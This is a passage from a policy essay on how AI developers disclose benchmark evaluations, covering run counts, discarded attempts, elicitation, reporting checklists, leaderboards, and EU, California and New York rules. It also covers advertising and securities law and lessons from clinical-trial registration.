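STREAM's criterion on uncertainty illustrates the gap in the table. It asks for the number of runs included in the reported statistics, which may be smaller than the number the team carried out. Suppose a team runs a benchmark six times and scores 44, 49, 50, 51, 52 and 54. The average is 50.0, with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the team decides that the 44 was a fluke and drops it, the average rises to 51.2 and the standard error falls to 0.9, which makes the score look more precise. The team can truthfully report five runs and earn full credit on the criterion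 without mentioning the sixth.

STREAM also asks whether developers tested under other conditions, partly to discourage cherry-picking. It counts only major changes, such as different safeguards or tools, and says a different sampling strategy usually isn't enough.

Practical constraints probably explain part of the gap. Ghosh and colleagues limited their cards to details likely to appear in published documents, because evaluators tend not to fill in long new forms. They leave pilot runs and similar decisions to preregistration systems. This makes the cards easy to adopt, but they omit a team's unpublished runs.

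### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, but only one did the first scoring for Gemini. All three members of the team then discussed every judgment, and they sent their conclusions to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

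Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the comparison were met at least partially by at least one report, and eight were met fully by at least one. Coverage was lower for individual tests. The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. The Claude report met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19 for its best-documented test.

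No company disclosed the most on every point. For a virology test that all three used, only Google gave labeled confidence intervals, but it left out the human experts' score, which the other two included. None of the companies gave full details of elicitation, so readers couldn't tell how hard each had tried to get a high score. None stated exactly what results would have changed its conclusions.

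All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, and all three reviewers had helped write the standard. The reviewers chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so the results probably make the industry's disclosure in spring 2025 look better than it was. They also thought reporting was becoming more detailed. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system cards give the number of attempts behind many of their attack success rates.

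Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 against their template, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest for describing their limitations, at 1.30, and what they tested, at 1.25. They averaged 0.35 for the auditors' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid.

### A survey of 101,843 results

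Ghosh and colleagues applied their automatic check to 101,843 results (101,955 in the main text, rather than the abstract) from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent of which lacked at least one required detail. The temperature was missing for 93.9 percent and the limit on output length for 95.6 percent. For agent benchmarks, the plan and the resource limits were always missing.

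The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide to the site, describes the remaining scores, about 3 percent, as having "complete setup documentation". That description is generous because the check for an ordinary benchmark requires only the temperature and the length limit. A score could pass without the number of attempts, the prompt or the seed. The guide's checklist for developers covers more, including seeds and a link to the code.

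However, a detail can be missing from the database even though the developer published it. The database draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteer contributions, so a temperature printed in a PDF counts only if a person or program copied it over. The survey compared 180 pairs of model and benchmark that had scores from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 percent of the basic details, and the developers' records contained 0.0 percent. Developers do sometimes publish these settings, as OpenAI did for Codex, so the zero seems to result partly from gaps in data collection.

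Comparing two reports of the same score could help when details are missing, but for 98.2 percent of the pairs only one party had published a score. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 cases (52 percent). Ghosh and colleagues didn't adjust for chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain that rate. In the earlier example of a 200-item test, where one run has a standard error of 2 points on the same items, two runs would differ by 5 points or more about 8 percent of the time. Differences in set-up probably account for much of the disagreement.

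### Twelve benchmark papers

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied their checklist to the papers that introduced 12 well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and the other four, including HumanEval and MMLU, are older tests that require a single answer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in each applicable field, based on the paper and its public code repository.

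| Field | Agent benchmarks (8) | Older benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings, attempts and aggregation rule | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The papers on agents scored slightly better than the older ones in the field that includes attempts, so the gap in the averages comes from other fields. None of the eight scored anything for cost, even though agents are expensive to run and a score can depend on the budget. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that researchers leave costs out because including them makes results look expensive, but call this speculation.

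A single auditor did the scoring in one pass, and some of the judgments look inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper says each model generated one solution per task and always took the highest-scoring token. It got 0.5 for model settings because it didn't name the software that ran its open model. The AgentBench paper gave similar information and didn't name the software either, but it got 1.0. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three scores. If three of the older benchmarks' scores fell by half a point each, the group's average would drop from 0.66 to about 0.56, still well above 0.38.

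The choice of papers limits the finding more than the scoring does. A paper that introduces a benchmark has a different purpose from a company's launch post, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi presume that later papers using SWE-bench describe their scaffolds better. The averages cover 12 papers and can't represent the whole field.

Every zero in the audit came from an omission, and the auditor found no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that testing software should write the record automatically at the end of each run, and they provide additions of about 30 lines that do this for two agent programs. Their form has no line for discarded attempts, but software that writes a file for every run would include those attempts, so a team would only have to publish the number of files.

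### A ten-line disclosure statement

The lists have enough in common to yield a short statement that a company could print under a chart. Suppose a launch post says: "Our new model fixes 71 percent of software bugs." Here is the same invented result with ten lines of disclosure:

| Line | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.1 as released, default settings, tested October 5–9 |
| Test | All 200 tasks of a public software-repair benchmark, version 2 |
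| Attempts | Five per task, 1,000 in all |
| Aggregation rule | 52 percent of attempts succeeded; 71 percent of bugs fixed at least once in five attempts, 30 percent all five times |
| Prompt search | 18 combinations of prompt and scaffold, one attempt each on 60 separate practice tasks; scores from 41 to 57 percent; best one used |
| Left out | A first run of 200 attempts, 31 percent successful, dropped because of a fault in the test server |
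| Judge | The benchmark's hidden tests; an engineer read 50 accepted fixes and found 4 wrong |
| Uncertainty | 46 to 58 percent for single attempts on similar tasks (95 percent interval) |
| Cost | At most one hour per attempt; $2 per attempt on average; $4,560 for all 2,280 attempts |
| Plan | Not registered; headline figure chosen after the results came in |

Every line except "Left out" appears in some form in at least two of the lists above. An honest headline would now read "Our new model fixes a bug in 52 percent of attempts, and fixes 71 percent of bugs at least once in five attempts."

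The statement also lets readers disagree with the company. The team made 2,280 attempts and used 1,000 for the score. A reader who doubts the team's explanation about the server can add the dropped run back in, which lowers the rate from 52 to 48.5 percent. The reader might also ask whether the team would have inspected the server after a high score.

The engineer's check matters about as much. If 8 percent of all accepted fixes are wrong, as in the sample of 50, the true rate per attempt is about 48 percent. The winning set-up scored 57 percent on the practice set and 52 percent on the test. The drop is explained by the search line, which shows that the team picked the best of 18 set-ups. Such drops are common when the choice is made on a small set.

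An output that readers can check themselves, such as a factorization, needs fewer lines of disclosure. The lines on search and cost should be longer for a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, because they show how hard the testers tried.

### A full record of a weak test

None of these lines would have fixed a problem with the virology test in the 2025 model reports. OpenAI's report disclosed that it used a version in which the model picks one answer from several, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which a model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The single-answer version may have been too easy to separate them, and more detail about the attempts behind the two scores of 59 would not have revealed the difference.

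Moghadasi and Ghaderi call disclosure "a necessary but not sufficient condition for trustworthiness". A paper could get full marks on their checklist even if it used the wrong benchmark for its question or tested a model that had seen the answers in training. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests are badly flawed. Staufer and colleagues would give a report the top score for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed it and explained why.

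The invented result has this weakness too. Its 200 tasks are public, so the model may have been trained on some of the fixes. If so, the ten lines would still be accurate, but the 52 percent would overstate how well the model repairs new bugs. Checking this would require testing it on bugs that were not in its training data.

Readers also cannot verify the company's statement that the team tried 18 combinations and dropped one run. Automatic logs would make a false count harder to produce, but only if someone outside the company could inspect them.

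## Who could enforce disclosure

Automatic logs would make a company's account of its sampling easier to check, but only if somebody could require the company to keep them and hand them over. Conferences, leaderboards, outside testers, regulators and courts all have some power to do this, though a company that announces a score on its own website can avoid most of them.

### Conferences and journals

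The machine learning conference NeurIPS has the most developed rules. NeurIPS (2026) rejects any paper submitted without its checklist of 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or not applicable and a short justification. Question 7 is whether the paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance. Authors who answer yes are supposed to state which kinds of variation the error bars cover.

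NeurIPS tells authors that answering no on its paper checklist is generally not grounds for rejection, and it gives the computing needed for error bars as an example of an acceptable reason. The policy is sensible, because authors who expected a penalty for an honest no would be tempted to answer yes.

Under the guidelines for question 8 of the 2026 NeurIPS checklist, on computing resources, authors should disclose whether the project used more computing than the paper reports, for example on "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper". A team could comply by writing that it ran some preliminary experiments, without saying how many. The checklist has no line for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, unlike an older checklist for the field hosted by McGill University.

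The NeurIPS (2026) conference handbook includes disclosure of the information needed to reproduce results in its Code of Ethics, and authors can lose their publication for a serious violation. But reviewers rarely see a team's logs, so they are unlikely to notice an unreported run.

### Whether checklists change papers

The organizers of NeurIPS 2019 tried a checklist, a code-sharing policy and a program for reproducing results. They reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) that they had no conclusive evidence that these measures improved papers. On 36 percent of submissions, authors marked error bars as not applicable. About 40 percent of authors said they had provided code, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5 percent of those submissions.

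Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analyzed 10,405 checklists that authors filled in for four language-technology conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors reported eight of ten items more often than in a sample of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. The real improvement is probably smaller, because researchers read the 2018 papers themselves but relied on authors' own answers for the later ones. Reporting rates hardly changed from one conference to the next.

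Papers with more yes answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but papers that answered yes to every item were accepted less often than that trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors had not answered accurately. Two of the four conferences had asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, so asking about attempts is practical, but a conference that relies on authors' answers can't tell whether the number is right.

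Medical journals have better evidence on checklists. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* reports a trial in which PLOS ONE requested a checklist for a random half of 1,689 manuscripts on animal research. No manuscript in either group complied fully. Reporting improved on only one item, animal husbandry, from 52.1 to 74.1 percent of manuscripts.

*A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* is more encouraging. Reporting of three details, including randomization and blinding, improved by at least 65 percentage points at journals where a checklist was mandatory, compared with at most 25 points at journals where it was not. The checklist was not assigned at random, so other differences between the journals may explain part of the gap. Still, editors may get better reporting by requiring a few items than by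 requesting a long form.

Software could help check the checklist answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model compared 234 papers with their checklists. Over 70 percent of the authors who answered a survey found it useful. But the researchers showed that authors could get better marks by having an AI rewrite their justifications, without improving the paper.

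### Signed records of every run

Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that conferences should require evidence that authors can't edit. Their tool, K-Veritas, records a program's code, its printed output and the computer's activity while the program runs. It reduces this record to a short string called a hash, which would change if anyone altered the record. An independent server then signs the hash without seeing the data.

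The tool also counts runs, including failed and interrupted ones. One public record, for training a small language model in October 2026, lists one run in total, one kept and none failed. A researcher who ran an experiment 40 times under the tool and published the best run would have to submit a record showing 40 runs.

A researcher could still run the experiment 39 times without the tool and turn it on for the fortieth run. Keita and Homan acknowledge this gap and suggest combining their system with preregistration. They also admit that a user who controls the operating system could feed the tool false information. They estimate that conferences could make such records compulsory three to eight years after first adoption.

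### Leaderboards

Leaderboard operators can refuse to list a score, so they can set conditions that a company would not accept from a stranger. The SWE-bench leaderboard, for example, has asked teams to confirm that their systems don't attempt the same task more than once, and to upload records of the runs. If such a rule counts only submitted answers, a system can draft ten fixes, submit one, and still comply. Leaderboards can also require teams to report cost, as Princeton's does, which would partly reveal the other nine drafts.

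The organizers of the ImageNet competition once punished a team for exceeding their limit of two submissions a week to the test server. In 2015 they announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, and they barred it from submitting for a year. They could detect the breach because they ran the server. Organizers who accept finished scores by email couldn't tell how many attempts a team had made.

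In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people had reviewed the benchmark, what unstated requirements its tests impose, how its makers had tried to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and rejected in February 2026 as a measure of the strongest models. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30 percent of that benchmark's public tasks were broken. It did not publish which tasks had failed its review.

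Ganhotra's trail describes the benchmark and would need extra lines for the attempts, prompts and discarded runs behind each score. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposal from agent researchers, covers some of this. It recommends a standard format for publishing the records of agents' runs, after a survey of 50 code repositories showed that researchers were publishing scores without those records.

Neither proposal would cover scores that never appear on a public leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a score of 73.1 percent on "Expert-SWE (Internal)". Ganhotra notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it had built or checked the benchmark. He wants companies to publish an audit trail for internal benchmarks too, but he has no way to compel them to do so.

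### Developers and outside evaluators

Developers set rules for themselves in their safety frameworks and report the results in system cards. They decide what to include, and the amount of detail can vary within one company. Staufer and colleagues scored four Google DeepMind documents for completeness of reporting, with averages of 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 out of 2. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes adherence to reporting standards in its field as "voluntary, uneven, and largely unaudited".

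An outside evaluator can rerun a test, which for some claims is better than disclosure. For example, running a company's chosen prompt on new questions gives a score that isn't inflated by picking the luckiest prompt, even if the evaluator doesn't know how many prompts the company tried. But a rerun can't show how many failed attempts lay behind a single discovery or what the company spent on it.

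Evaluators usually need the developer's permission to test a model, and they often get limited access and little time, which makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability. To find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, they may need a version without safeguards, which ordinary customers can't get. Government testers such as the UK's AISI also rely on developers' cooperation for access before release.

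The public often learns the results of outside evaluations from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods. An evaluator could avoid this by insisting, before the work starts, on the right to publish how many attempts it made, what prompts it used and what access it had, after a short delay for the developer to object to dangerous details.

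### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, EU regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused and must show its compliance in another way.

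The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the Code's elicitation duty as requiring "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize under-elicitation". The methods must also match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. Examples include changing the scaffold, the prompts, and the compute a model uses when it answers. The institute counts pass@5 results as an example of adjusting that compute, so on its reading the duty covers the number of attempts.

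*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows signatories to use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that gave a model one attempt at each hacking task, with a plain prompt, would therefore have trouble defending a low score.

Signatories must send the regulator a report on each model before releasing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists risk analysis, safety measures and external evaluations among the report's contents. The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the regulator can ask for more. Random sampling keeps a company from sending only flattering examples, but five samples are too few to estimate a success rate. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, five random samples will all be failures about 17 percent of the time.

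The Code makes outside evaluation the default. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), it exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and companies that can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators are supposed to get adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

Most of this information goes to the regulator, so the Code may improve a company's testing without helping someone who reads its launch post.

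### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to New York's similar RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, and California's uses the same threshold. A model trained with less computing falls outside both laws, however capable it is.

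Every developer of a covered model must publish a transparency report, but most of the required contents are basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses listed in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they must give the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The firm calls the reports under the two laws identical.

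Neither state's duty mentions attempts, prompts or elicitation. A company could probably comply by writing that its model stayed below the danger threshold in its cyber tests and that an outside firm helped, even if the model had only one attempt at each task.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force; power to fine began in August 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
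| Duty on elicitation | Yes, for signatories of the Code | No | No |
| Duty to publish attempts | No | No | No |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new office |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The state laws might still affect sampling disclosure indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework promises to make ten attempts per task and state the number of attempts in every report, breaking that promise violates the law. This also gives cautious developers a reason to leave such promises out. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a confident claim that a model cannot do something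 dangerous if the company knew the test behind it was weak.

New York may have more room to add detail because the new office can adopt rules to implement the law. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the office is part of the state's financial regulator, which has experience inspecting companies. But the legislature dropped the strongest tool, third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that earlier drafts included them and that the final law also lowers the fines.

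Both laws also face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### Advertising and securities law

Consumer protection law can cover the ordinary scores that developers publish when they launch a model, such as the share of software bugs it fixes, because it forbids deceptive claims about products. Some authorities have already applied it to claims about AI error rates. Rules about catastrophic risk don't cover these scores.

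Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate, and the two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that if it advertised such a figure, it would disclose what the figure meant and how it had calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to check it.

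That settlement required disclosure of a measurement procedure without relying on a law about AI evaluations. It also shows how much evidence some claims need. Under the earlier rule for samples with zero errors, supporting a rate below one in 100,000 requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors.

US securities law forbids companies from misstating important facts to investors or leaving out facts when the omission makes a statement misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over silence alone. The omission has to turn something the company said into a half-truth. "Our model fixes 71 percent of bugs" might qualify if the company left out that the model had five attempts at each bug and that the winning attempt was chosen using an answer key. A vague boast about the model's coding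 ability probably wouldn't qualify.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal logs, which few of the other enforcers can do. But lawsuits are slow and come after the harm, and investors who sue must show that the missing fact mattered. In the US, competitors can sue over false advertising, and they have the expertise to spot a misleading chart. They may hesitate if their own charts have the same problem. In the dispute over Grok 3, xAI said this was true of OpenAI's charts.

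### What happened with clinical trials

Medicine has used both publishers and the law to enforce disclosure. In 2005 the editors of leading medical journals began publishing trial results only if researchers had registered the trial before enrolling patients. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October of that year, an increase of 73 percent.

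A US law of 2007 went further and required many trials to post their results, usually within a year of completion, with fines of over $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41 percent had reported on time, and 64 percent had reported at all. The government had not yet fined anyone.

Posting results takes more work than registering, so the two records aren't a clean comparison of journals with regulators. But the journals withheld something researchers wanted, while the government didn't use the large fine it could have imposed.

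Registration also let outsiders catch changes to a trial's plan. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five top medical journals with their registered plans or protocols and found that 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the letters. A registry of AI evaluations would allow the same check, but someone would have to compare the published results with the plans, and editors may not welcome the findings.

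AI companies don't need a journal to publish their scores, so the editors' method won't work directly on a launch post. Leaderboards have the power most like that of editors, at least while companies want to appear on them. Large customers have some too, since a hospital or a government department can refuse to buy a system that comes without a record of how its maker tested it.

### Objections to mandatory disclosure

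Small research groups worry about cost. Counting attempts costs almost nothing, but running more of them can be expensive, and a rule that required ten runs of every agent benchmark would exclude many universities. A disclosure rule doesn't need to set a minimum number of runs, so a student who could afford only one would report one run and a wide error bar. Thresholds in the state laws already exempt small developers, and Keita and Homan say that using their tool means adding a short prefix to an existing command.

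Companies also have trade secrets, and detailed logs could help a rival copy a valuable prompt or scaffold. Disclosing the number of attempts, the aggregation rule and the number of configurations tried would reveal much less. Keita and Homan propose tiers of detail, with a minimal tier of final scores, dates, software versions and random seeds for companies that can't share more. That tier leaves out the number of runs, which would be a mistake for AI evaluations because it is among the most useful and least secret facts.

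*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, recommending transparency about procedures and validity checks rather than about live test questions. It calls transparency "a weak governance instrument" but a precondition for stronger ones.

A company can disclose material that really is secret or dangerous, such as the text of a successful attack, to a regulator in confidence. The EU's model reports work roughly this way. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from published documents if they explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Confidential disclosure does little for the public unless the regulator can confirm or correct what the company has announced. Companies could reasonably publish the counts and send the attack texts only to the regulator.

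The objection that disclosure rules encourage box-ticking is harder to answer. In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) criticizes NeurIPS for expanding its error-bar question from a single line in 2021 into a longer set of statistical rules. He thought the original question was reasonable, because some methods give stable results and others vary wildly. Longer forms can also lead to careless answers, as the papers marked yes on every item suggest.

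Random audits would make careless or false answers riskier. Suppose a company publishes 40 results and misreports four of them. An auditor who picks ten at random and inspects the logs has a 70 percent chance of catching at least one. A conference could randomly audit a few dozen accepted papers a year, which would cost far less than checking them all.

The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. If a regulator audits a company in one year out of ten, and each audit has a 70 percent chance of finding a violation, a $1 million fine costs the company an average of $70,000 a year. A better launch chart could easily be worth more than that to a large developer. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue $300 million, or an average of $21 million a year at the same odds.
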